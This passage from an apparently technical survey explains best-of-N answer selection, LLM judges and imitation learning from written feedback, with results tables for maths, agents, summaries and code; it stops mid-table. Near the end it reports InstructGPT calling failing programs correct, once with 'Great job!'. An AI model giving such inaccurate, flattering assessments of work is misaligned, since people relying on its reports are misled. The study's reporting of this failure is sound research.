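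The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of mathematics problems and on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will output. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with 32 candidates on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the others. Dashes mark tasks where the candidates often did not fit in the prompt.

| Method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
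| First usable sample | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | – | 85.7 | – | 41.3 |
| Self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority voting | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Voting weighted by self-certainty rank | 26.7 | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |

On every task, self-certainty alone beat the first usable sample but lost to majority voting. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives a likely reason. In a vote, correct answers cluster while errors scatter, so the errors largely cancel out. Picking the single highest-scoring answer lacks this protection, and each added candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to score unusually high. The paper describes a different score that got worse with more candidates for this reason. Self-certainty kept improving with more candidates, but more slowly than voting.

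The method in the last row of the table combines self-certainty with voting. The system ranks the N candidates by self-certainty and gives each one's final answer (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes, where r is the candidate's rank. Suppose p is 1 and five candidates, from most to least certain, answer 12, 15, 15, 9 and 12. Their answers get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 15 wins with 7 votes, against 6 for 12 and 2 for 9. Self-certainty alone would have picked 12, and a plain vote would have tied 12 and 15. Setting p to 0 gives a plain vote, and a very large p selects the top candidate's answer.

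The gains over plain voting are small, at most 0.7 points in the table. The best value of p varied with the number of candidates, and Kang and colleagues found good values by trying several on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from that search. Self-certainty is more useful where exact voting is impossible. On LiveCodeBench, it beat greedy decoding with both models tested, including the Llama model for which Universal Self-Consistency had failed.

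Averaging over a whole solution may also hide the part that matters. Bahuguna tested a related measure, entropy, on Qwen's solutions, which averaged 602 tokens. Nearly all of the average entropy came from ordinary words around the answer, so it mostly measured fluency. Looking only at the answer letter didn't solve the problem. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the model typically gave that sample's letter at least 700 million times the probability of the next most likely option. This margin was somewhat larger for right answers than for wrong ones across the whole benchmark, but not among samples for the same question.

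### Separate grading and the trouble with average agreement

A model can instead grade each candidate in a separate prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest grade. This takes one call per candidate, and the calls can run in parallel. Developers often check such a judge by correlating its grades with human or reference scores over many answers. The correlation can be high even if the judge chooses poorly between answers to the same question. A high AUROC across different questions has the same limitation.

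Suppose two answers to an easy question have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge grades the easy pair 0.8 and 0.9 and the hard pair 0.2 and 0.3. It picks the worse answer both times, yet its correlation with the reference is about 0.95 because it scores both easy answers well above both hard ones.

Tied scores cause a related problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. An oracle that always picks the best answer gets 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top grade, the system has to pick at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74.

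Landesberg found both problems in practice. GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Llama models wrote the answers, so GPT-5 was not judging its own outputs. The grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest grade achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over choosing at random. GPT-5 could give any grade from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

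A benchmark can hide this weakness if it includes some obviously bad answers. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain recovered rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

Judges also differ a good deal in how much of the possible gain they recover. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6%. A small pilot used a setup closer to ordinary best-of-N, with four samples from a single model for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1 mini's grades had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's reference scores but recovered just 2.2% of the possible gain. With so few prompts, the 2.2% figure is very uncertain.

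Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of grading each separately, removes most ties. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and it recovered 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1%. But this advantage disappeared when the judge had to find the best of four answers by comparing every pair. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% of the possible gain with pairwise comparison and 79.8% with separate grades, and pairwise comparison used about twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1 mini also did worse with pairwise comparison.

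Another remedy is to grade each answer several times and average the grades. In a 500-prompt test, averaging five grades cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Regrading just the top two answers when their grades were close achieved 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

### Generative selection

Grading candidates separately misses some evidence that comparing them would reveal. If two solutions give different answers to the same mathematics problem, at least one contains an error, and the step where they first differ is a good place to look for it. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model a problem with several numbered solutions. They prompted it to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions, rule out solutions with clear errors and compare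 the rest. The model then ended its reasoning with the number of the solution it judged best.

Long prompts limit how many solutions the model can compare at once, so the researchers summarized the solutions and ran a tournament. With 64 candidates, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then compares the four winners. This takes five comparisons in two rounds. A knockout between pairs takes 63 comparisons in six rounds and was no more accurate in their tests.

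In the main test, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems and then chose among them. Individual solutions were right 60.0% of the time.

| Method | Correct | Share of possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained reward model | 66.8% | 27% |
| Majority voting | 68.4% | 33% |
| QwQ grades each solution separately | 69.1% | 36% |
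| QwQ compares solutions, one tournament | 72.1% | 48% |
| QwQ compares solutions, vote over eight tournaments | 73.4% | 53% |
| Oracle selection | 85.2% | 100% |

Since the same model graded and compared the same solutions, the gap between 69.1% and 72.1% is fairly direct evidence that comparing works better than grading, at least in mathematics. The comparisons used computation that could have gone into generating more solutions, so Toshniwal and colleagues also tested 16 solutions plus 16 comparisons against a vote over 32 solutions. Comparison scored higher, with 71.9% against 68.0% for QwQ and 87.1% against 84.4% for the stronger DeepSeek-R1. With only four solutions and four comparisons, however, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than with a vote over eight solutions.

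Small models are poor at choosing the right answer from several samples unless they are specifically trained to do it. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, for this task. They collected 37,000 mathematics problems that the model solved less than half the time and checked its solutions automatically. Each training prompt contained between two and 16 solutions, of which at least one but no more than half were correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for picking a correct solution. They trained a second copy of the model in the same way on programming problems.

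The table shows results on eight candidates from the original 1.7B model. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single sample | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority voting | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | – |
| 1.7B model, prompt only | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
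| 1.7B model, trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| 8B model, prompt only | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Oracle selection | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

Without training, the 1.7B model chose hardly better than chance. After training on mathematics, it chose almost as well as a model nearly five times its size. Its lead over majority voting is less certain, because each AIME has only 30 problems and the 1.7-point lead in 2024 amounts to half a problem. The trained model also chose well among better candidates. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, it reached 78.3% on AIME 2025, the same as Qwen3-8B choosing among them itself.

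Training the selector on code helped less, and the selector trained on mathematics chose among programs about as well as the one trained on code. The researchers think this is partly because the tests miss some faults, so training can reward the selector for choosing a faulty program. They also suggest that programs are harder to compare, because the selector has to consider unusual inputs and running time as well as the basic method.

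Some systems save money by comparing samples only when their answers disagree. *ReSolve* (2026) accepts the common answer when the samples agree. Otherwise, a model reads the samples' reasoning and checks, repairs or completes it. The system adds the new solutions to the pool and repeats the process until it accepts an answer or reaches its limit on calls. When every sample makes the same mistake, such a system accepts the answer without the check that might have caught the mistake.

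### Research agents and tool calls

An AI agent's output may be a long record of searches, tool calls and reasoning instead of one answer, which makes comparison harder. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) copied records and reports from research agents and planted one flaw in each copy, such as an invented citation or a search that ignored part of the question. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy. The best of 14 judges did so for 45.7% of the flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in final reports. Because ties counted as failures, a success rate below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing.

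The judges did worse when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once instead of just one. Some of that drop is due to chance, since a random pick is right half the time between two candidates and at most a fifth of the time among five or more. The drop was largest for the long records of the agents' work and smaller for final reports. A developer who knows only how often a judge gets single pairs right will overestimate how well it picks from a set. Showing the judge one step at a time helped it detect flaws, raising GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning pairs from 37.1% to 55.7%.

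Selection can also happen before an agent acts. In Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh's *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, proposed five next steps, and another call to GPT-4o picked one for the system to carry out. The researchers tested this with two prompts on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations where the agent has to follow company policies. The short prompt asked the model to judge whether a response was correct in context. The detailed one told it to check that the response followed the conversation, obeyed the stated policies and met any conditions for acting, such as confirming that a seat is available before booking it.

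| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Pick one of five, short prompt | 42.7% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Pick one of five, detailed prompt | 48.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| Grade all five, short prompt | 47.3% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Grade all five, detailed prompt | 46.7% | 65.8% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

The agent did slightly worse when picking used the short prompt than with no selector, while the detailed prompt raised its average by 3.8 points. Even with the detailed prompt, picking did not help on retail tasks. Under both prompts, grading each option worked better than picking one directly, the opposite of the result for QwQ on mathematics. The averages come from three runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

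The detailed prompt did not help in every use of the same judge. When GPT-4o wrote feedback on a single proposed step and the agent then revised the step, the average was 55.8% with the short prompt, the best result in the study, and 52.9% with the detailed one.

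## From written feedback to a reward in summarisation

GPT-4o's comment on a proposed step in a customer service conversation could improve only that step. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) uses written comments to train the model, so that its first attempts improve and nobody has to repeat the comment. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested ILF on summaries of Reddit posts. Its GPT-3 models are many generations old, but the study is still informative because people ranked the results of almost every stage, including the one where the model chose among its own revisions.

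### The algorithm

For each post, ILF works as follows:

1. An instruction-tuned model writes an initial summary.
2. A person writes language feedback on that summary.
3. The model reads the post, the initial summary and the feedback, and writes five refinements.
4. The same model scores each refinement, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.
5. The developers finetune a model to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone.

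The finetuned model's input doesn't include the feedback, so the model doesn't need any to summarise a new post. Developers can then collect feedback on its summaries and repeat the process. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same algorithm to programs, with unit tests as the judge in step 4.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives an example. The initial summary was about whether the author should question her "committed" boyfriend about a visit to an old flame. The person giving feedback objected to the word "committed" and wanted the summary to mention that the boyfriend had already denied the visit and had lied before. The chosen refinement made all three changes.

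In the 2023 version, the judge in step 4 is InstructRM. It is given the post, the initial summary, the feedback and one refinement, and has to answer whether the refinement incorporates the feedback. The score is the yes-or-no score described earlier. Because the wording of a prompt can change the answer, a team member new to the project wrote five versions, two of which use "True" or "False" as the answers instead. InstructRM averages the five scores, so a refinement that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.70.

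The same model, OpenAI's text-davinci-001, wrote the initial summaries, refined them and scored the refinements, so step 4 is self-selection. The researchers call it FeedME. OpenAI did not let customers finetune it, so in step 5 the researchers finetuned the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

### Deriving the objective

The mathematical case for ILF starts from an ideal that nobody can sample from. For a given post, imagine a distribution p* over all possible summaries x, in which better summaries are more probable:

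p*(x) = exp(βR(x)) / Z

R(x) is the reward of a summary, β controls how strongly the distribution favours high rewards, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The goal is a model π whose own probabilities are as close as possible to p*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch, and is zero when the two distributions are identical:

KL(p*, π) = Σₓ p*(x) log p*(x) − Σₓ p*(x) log π(x)

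Training changes only π, so the first sum stays fixed, and minimising the divergence means maximising Σₓ p*(x) log π(x). Maximising this sum is ordinary finetuning on summaries drawn from p*. But this sum covers every possible text, and computing Z would require the reward of each one.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from a different distribution, q, and correcting for the difference:

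Σₓ p*(x) log π(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p*(x) / q(x)] · log π(x)

The two sides are equal as long as q gives some probability to every summary that p* does. In ILF, drawing from q means carrying out steps 1 to 3. The chance of getting a particular refinement x adds up all the routes to it, through every initial summary x₀ and every comment f:

q(x) = Σ P(x₀) · P(f | x₀) · P(x | x₀, f)

Each sampled refinement then gets a weight in the finetuning. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 removes the unknown constant Z:

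wᵢ = [exp(βRᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] / Σⱼ [exp(βRⱼ) / q(xⱼ)]

Dividing by q stops common refinements from counting too much, since they already turn up more often. But nobody can calculate q(xᵢ), because that would take a sum over every comment a person might have written. Scheurer and colleagues therefore treat q as the same for every refinement, which leaves weights that depend only on the rewards:

wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

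They then let β grow without limit. Suppose three refinements have rewards of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50.

| β | Weight at reward 0.70 | Weight at reward 0.65 | Weight at reward 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the limit, only the best refinement counts, and the objective is to maximise the average of log π(x_best) over the posts. This is supervised finetuning on one chosen refinement per post, as in step 5.

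### Testing the simplifications

Two refinements of similar quality can easily differ in probability by a factor of thousands, because token probabilities multiply. This weakens the argument for a constant q, which is that good human feedback makes all the refinements good. In the 2024 version of the derivation, Chen and colleagues assume only that q is "relatively constant".

Even a small difference in q can change the weights. Suppose the first refinement, with a reward of 0.70, was four times as likely to come up as each of the others. At a β of 10, the correct weights would be 0.25, 0.61 and 0.14, so the second refinement would count most. At a β of 100, the first refinement's weight would rise to 0.97, because the gap in reward outweighs the factor of four. As β grows without limit, the first refinement gets all the weight, whatever the values of q. Treating q as constant therefore doesn't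 affect which of the five refinements developers keep when they keep only the best one.

The result still depends on which five refinements FeedME generates. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that finetuning on samples weighted by reward fits the model to the sampling distribution multiplied by the reward, not to the reward alone. An ILF model therefore learns to write the kind of refinement that FeedME already tended to write, but favours those that score highly. An excellent summary that FeedME would almost never produce has almost no influence on the training, however probable it is under p*.

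Keeping only the best refinement has drawbacks. If two refinements score 0.70 and 0.69, the first gets all the weight, although a slight rewording of the prompts might reverse their order. With a β of 10, their weights would be 0.52 and 0.48. The training data also never contain two good summaries of the same post, even though Scheurer and colleagues say an advantage of their objective over reinforcement learning is that it targets a range of good outputs instead of a single best policy. However, the method is simple and doesn't require InstructRM's scores to be calibrated.

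Another substitution may matter more than either simplification. R stands for the quality of the summary in the definition of p*, but InstructRM's question is whether the refinement incorporates the feedback. Scheurer and colleagues argue that quality is easier to assess with the initial summary and the feedback at hand. That is plausible, but a refinement can add the missing detail mentioned in the feedback and also invent a different one, and a judge answering the literal question should still say yes.

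*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a link between finetuning on selected outputs and reinforcement learning for the simple case where a correct output gets a reward of 1 and any other output gets 0. Let u be the probability of an output under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated the data. The expected reward is the average of u over the generated outputs, counting incorrect ones as 0. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, raising the log probability of the correct outputs raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact at the start of training, when u is 1, and becomes looser as the model moves away from the one that generated the data.

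### Which models could follow feedback

ILF depends on a model that can revise a text as instructed. To test this ability, Scheurer and colleagues generated sentences with up to ten insults and told models to remove up to three specific ones, leaving the rest unchanged. In one example, the model had to remove "jerk" from a sentence that also called someone a nice person and an idiot. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

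| Model | Ada (smallest) | Babbage (1 billion parameters) | Curie (6.7 billion) | Davinci (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning | 1.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 35.8% |

Only the largest models succeeded with any regularity, and they still failed more than 60% of the time. Instruction tuning did not help. The researchers used only 175-billion-parameter models from then on. These figures probably understate how well the models could revise summaries, because the test required an exact match and a summary can incorporate a comment in many different wordings.

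### The Reddit dataset

The data consist of Reddit posts with their titles, split into 5,000 for training, 200 for development, 500 for validation and 698 for the final test. FeedME generated three summaries of each post. An annotator gave comparison feedback by choosing the better of the first two, and wrote language feedback on the third. The same annotator then wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. The 31 annotators worked through the data-labelling company Surge AI. The dataset and all the human evaluations together cost $40,000.

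Annotators had to describe the summary's most important shortcoming, in any form they liked. Most comments (77%) were about coverage, meaning the summary left out something important. Another 16% were about accuracy and 5% about coherence. The comments averaged 20 tokens, the initial summaries 29 and the annotators' own summaries 41.

The annotators' summaries set a high standard for the models. Earlier studies had used Reddit users' summaries of their own posts for comparison, and evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to these 72% of the time. Judgments of summaries are also noisy. On ten posts that many annotators labelled, pairs of annotators agreed on the better summary 70% of the time.

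Annotators took 62 seconds on average to choose between two summaries, 183 seconds to write feedback, and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. For texts this short, writing feedback takes about as long as three comparisons and only 7% less time than writing the whole answer. The saving could be much larger for a long report or a program, where writing the answer takes far longer than pointing out a fault.

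The dataset has stayed in use longer than the models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Text2Grad* to train a model that marks the good and bad phrases within a summary.

### What feedback and selection added to the refinements

Evaluators ranked several versions of each summary on the validation posts to separate the effects of revising, feedback and selection. A version's win rate is the share of comparisons it won against the initial summary, with ties counting as half a win. Annotators also checked whether each version addressed the most important point in the feedback.

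| Version | Win rate against the initial summary | Dealt with the main point of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with feedback, picked at random from five | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with feedback, picked by InstructRM | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Summary written by an annotator | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Half of the improvement over an even 50% came from just telling the model to write a better summary. Feedback added 4.5 points and selection another 5.2. The standard errors, which estimate how far each figure might be off by chance, are about two points, so it isn't clear whether feedback or selection helped more.

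Feedback had a larger effect on what the refinements contained. The share that addressed the annotator's main point rose from 30.8% to 49.6%, and selection raised it to 57.4%. InstructRM therefore had some success in answering the question in its prompts. Still, more than two in five of the selected refinements missed the main point, and these went into the training data too.

### Results after finetuning

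The main test measured each model's win rate against the annotators' own summaries on the 698 test posts. GPT-3 reached 31.3% after finetuning on 5,000 refinements, 28.9% after finetuning on the annotators' summaries of the same posts, and 27.3% after finetuning on FeedME's initial summaries. FeedME without any finetuning reached 22.5%. With feedback on only 100 posts, finetuning on refinements and finetuning on initial summaries both gave 19.6%, which was worse than FeedME without finetuning.

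Evaluators clearly preferred the annotators' summaries to the refinements, so it is odd that the refinements made better training data. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the refinements were easier for GPT-3 to imitate, and they found that before any finetuning it predicted the words of refinements more accurately than those of the human summaries. But finetuning on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its original behaviour than finetuning on human summaries did, with a KL divergence of 1.10 against 0.55, which fits this explanation less well. The researchers had expected the opposite result.

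The advantage may not be real. The gap of 2.4 points is not much larger than the standard error of 1.7 on each figure, and it nearly vanished in a second evaluation where people ranked the same summaries alongside different competitors.

| Method | Win rate against annotators' summaries, second evaluation |
|---|---|
| ILF model, separately trained reward model picks from 64 samples | 50.8% |
| FeedME, same reward model picks from 64 samples | 45.1% |
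| ILF model, one sample | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on annotators' summaries, one sample | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 finetuned to write feedback and then a refinement | 26.1% |

The claim that the system summarised about as well as people rests on the top result, 50.8%. The judge behind this result was OPT-13B, a Meta model that the researchers had finetuned on the 5,000 human comparisons, so the result did not come from self-selection. On new pairs of summaries, the judge agreed with people's choices 73.4% of the time. The 50.8% is not directly comparable with the 31.3% from the first evaluation, because the ILF model's score rose by almost five points between the two evaluations even though its summaries had not changed.

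In the second evaluation, the reward model made much more difference than ILF. Letting it choose from 64 samples raised the ILF model's result from 36.0% to 50.8%. Replacing FeedME with the ILF model, while keeping the same reward model, raised the result from 45.1% to 50.8%. The comparisons used to train the reward model also took a third as long to collect as the language feedback. However, the ILF model alone takes less computation to run, because it writes one summary per post instead of 64.

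Scheurer and colleagues repeated the process for up to three rounds of 100 posts each, and compared each model with one trained on the same number of refinements from the first round alone. The win rate was 49.4% after two rounds and 50.9% after three, so fresh feedback on the newer models' summaries brought no clear benefit. When they finetuned GPT-3 from scratch on the pooled refinements from all three rounds, the win rate rose to 55.6%. They guess that a model forgets earlier rounds when it trains on each in turn, but this doesn't explain why pooling just two rounds gave 48.9%.

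### How good the self-selection was

To test InstructRM directly, Scheurer and colleagues had people rank the five refinements of each development post, then calculated how often each selection method's choice beat a random pick. The reward models in the last two rows were trained on the 5,000 human comparisons.

| Selection method | Win rate against a random pick | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
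| InstructRM, average of five prompts | 56.0% | 3.0 |
| InstructRM, best single prompt | 58.0% | 2.9 |
| InstructRM, worst single prompt | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| Similarity between feedback and refinement | 48.3% | 3.0 |
| Longest refinement | 65.0% | 2.7 |
| Reward model based on OPT-13B | 63.3% | 2.7 |
| Reward model based on GPT-3 | 61.8% | 2.9 |

Scheurer and colleagues conclude from the 56.0% score that a language model can evaluate its own output "to some extent". The score is two standard errors above chance, so luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The better score on the validation posts makes a real effect more likely. But the effect was small and depended on the prompt. Four of the five prompts scored between 55% and 58%, and the fifth did no better than chance. Averaging did not beat the best prompt, but it meant the researchers didn't need to know in advance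 which prompt was best.

If the random pick came from the same five refinements, a perfect selector would score at most 90% in this test, because the two picks would match a fifth of the time and each match would count as half a win. The ceiling would be lower if some refinements were equally good. With a 90% ceiling, InstructRM achieved about 15% of the possible gain over a random pick, and choosing the longest refinement achieved about 38%.

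The similarity method in the table comes from the 2022 version of the work, which had no InstructRM. An embedding model turned the feedback and each of 20 refinements into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. The system kept the refinement whose list was closest to that of the feedback. This works if the feedback describes what a better summary would contain. In 2022 it usually did, because two of the researchers wrote all of it and were instructed to say how the summary should improve. Selecting by similarity raised the win rate against initial summaries from 60.5% to 67.0%.

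The 2023 annotators could word their feedback however they liked, and the method did no better than chance on that feedback. It could fail, for example, when an annotator writes that a summary is wrong to call the couple married. A refinement that still mentions marriage may be closer to that comment than one that corrects the mistake. InstructRM avoids this problem because the model treats the comment as an instruction and can score a refinement higher for leaving something out.

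The 2022 version also reported summaries of near-human quality, but on much weaker evidence. GPT-3 finetuned on only 100 chosen refinements had a win rate of 51.0% against human summaries, with a standard error of five percentage points. The human summaries were those Reddit users wrote for their own posts, the weaker standard, and the researchers did the judging themselves.

### What length may explain

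A rule that counts tokens and ignores the post and the feedback scored nine points higher than InstructRM. It also did at least as well as two reward models trained on thousands of human judgments, so it is a strong baseline on this task, and InstructRM's poor performance doesn't fully explain the gap.

Longer refinements could well have been better here, because most of the feedback was about missing information, and adding it usually takes more words. The initial summaries averaged 29 tokens and the limit was 48, so there was room to add facts but little room for padding. Without a limit, choosing the longest refinement would reward rambling. The limit may also have helped because the researchers deleted any sentence it cut off, so the same rule would tend to avoid summaries that had lost their endings.

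Alternatively, the evaluators may have favoured length for its own sake. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and conciseness came fifth. Scheurer and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with refinements of equal length, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

Earlier work on the same kind of Reddit summaries gives some support to both. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people edited summaries to improve them, and other people compared the edited version with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% when it was shorter. A reward model trained on human comparisons preferred the longer edits about as often (89.2%) but the shorter ones only 66.0% of the time, so it often failed to prefer shorter edits that people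 recognised as improvements.

Such a bias can dominate training. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from reinforcement learning on human preferences in three settings. When a trained judge does no better than a length rule, it is therefore harder to conclude that it has learned to judge quality.

People do not always favour longer summaries, though. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), differences in length correlated only weakly with annotators' votes, at 0.17 on one set of news articles and 0.02 on another. Instructions can also change how people judge. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers had to judge how well each summary used the space it took up, and length had no significant effect on their ratings.

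Newer judges still tend to pick the longer summary. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models from 2024 and 2025 compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the longer summary 74% of the time, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The researchers then had the summarising models rewrite their summaries until a word counter confirmed that each was close to a tenth of its article's length. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The study had no human rankings, so we can't tell how many of the original wins the longer summaries deserved.

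With length under control, the order of the summaries became a larger problem. When Zarei and colleagues made the judges choose a winner and then swapped the two summaries, the verdict changed on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. InstructRM avoided this problem by scoring each refinement in a separate prompt.

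## Written feedback and selection in code generation

InstructRM judged summaries in place of human readers because no automatic check can determine whether a summary is good. For code, developers can run unit tests instead of having a model judge it. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) uses unit tests in this role to adapt ILF to code. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues extends these experiments.

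### ILF with unit tests as the judge

The tasks came from MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems for beginners, each with a description, a solution and three unit tests. The prompt included one of the tests to make the task clearer. The model was CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, which had learned to predict text and code but had no instruction tuning. The procedure was:

1. The model writes 30 programs for each task, and the researchers keep only the tasks where all 30 fail the tests.
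2. A person picks a failing program that looks easy to fix and writes one to four sentences on what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model, finetuned to make repairs, reads the program and the comment and writes 30 repaired versions.
4. The researchers run the unit tests and keep one of the passing repairs at random.
5. They finetune the original model to write the chosen repair from the task description alone.

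In ILF's derivation, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, all passing repairs tie, so choosing among them at random is reasonable.

One MBPP task asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The faulty program sorts the list and adds the first three numbers. It passes the test in the prompt, where the list is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 7 and the expected sum is 7 + 10 + 20 = 37. But given 0, 1, 2 and 3, it would return 3 instead of 6. According to the comment, the code finds the three smallest numbers rather than the three smallest positive ones, and needs to ignore negatives and 0. The repair adds one line, which removes zeros and negative numbers before sorting.

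In the example, a repair that removed negative numbers but kept 0 would pass any test whose list had no 0. With only three tests per task, some faulty repairs may have passed and gone into the training data.

The repair model learned from 44 tasks for which people had written both a comment and a repair. It then attempted 128 other tasks and produced at least one passing program for 78 of them. The researchers trained the final model on only those 78 programs and tested it on 100 further tasks. For comparison, they trained other copies of CodeGen-Mono on different solutions to the same 78 tasks.

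| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs from ILF | 36% | 68% |

A gain of ten points from 78 examples is large. ILF's three-point lead over human repairs is much less certain, since it amounts to about three more tasks solved out of 100. The standard error on a 36% pass rate over that many tasks can be as high as 4.8 points, and pass@10 is the same for both. It is safer to conclude that ILF's repairs were about as useful as human ones.

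The 78 examples don't include all the human work. Chen and colleagues count 122 comments, 44 for the repair model and 78 for the final one. People also commented on the 50 tasks where no repair passed, for a total of 172 comments, and wrote the 44 repairs. Annotators took an average of 27 minutes and earned $23 to write a comment and a repair together, so these figures don't show how much time comments alone would save.

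Training on MBPP's own solutions unexpectedly lowered pass@1. The researchers suggest this happened because some of the solutions were unlike anything CodeGen-Mono would write. They measured how unlikely each program was under the model before fine-tuning, and MBPP's solutions included more very unlikely programs than the repairs did. A repair starts from the model's own attempt, so it stays closer to what the model already writes. Scheurer and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why refinements made better training data than human summaries.

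### What the comments contributed

A passing repair doesn't prove that the comment helped, because the model might have fixed the program anyway. To test this, the researchers gave CodeGen-Mono one worked example before any finetuning and asked it to repair programs. Pass@10 was 13.8% with the right comments, but only 4.0% when each program came with a comment about a different program. The model was therefore using what the comments said, although it still failed on most tasks. Finetuning it to make repairs raised pass@10 to 47%.

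Comments that covered more bugs led to fewer successful repairs, even with the finetuned repair model. This may limit how well the method works on longer programs, which can have many bugs.

The researchers also replaced the people with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, which wrote both the comments and the repairs. The final model's pass@1 was 19% when InstructGPT's prompt contained one worked example and 25% with two, no better than before this training. Using more tasks, up to 200, helped a little, but the model still scored lower than with ILF.

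A review of 50 human comments and 50 from InstructGPT suggests why. Human comments addressed an average of 1.8 bugs, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. In 14% of its comments, InstructGPT wrote that nothing needed fixing, though every program had failed its tests. Another 8% were unrelated to the program. For example, InstructGPT wrote only "Great job!" about a program that counted capital letters when the task was to count the letters whose position in a word matches their position in the alphabet.

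Bad comments may not explain the whole difference, because InstructGPT's repairs were often right even when its comments were wrong. The 2024 appendix keeps the human comments and changes only the repair model, which helps separate their effects.

| Who wrote the comments | Who wrote the repairs | Pass@1 after training | Pass@10 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
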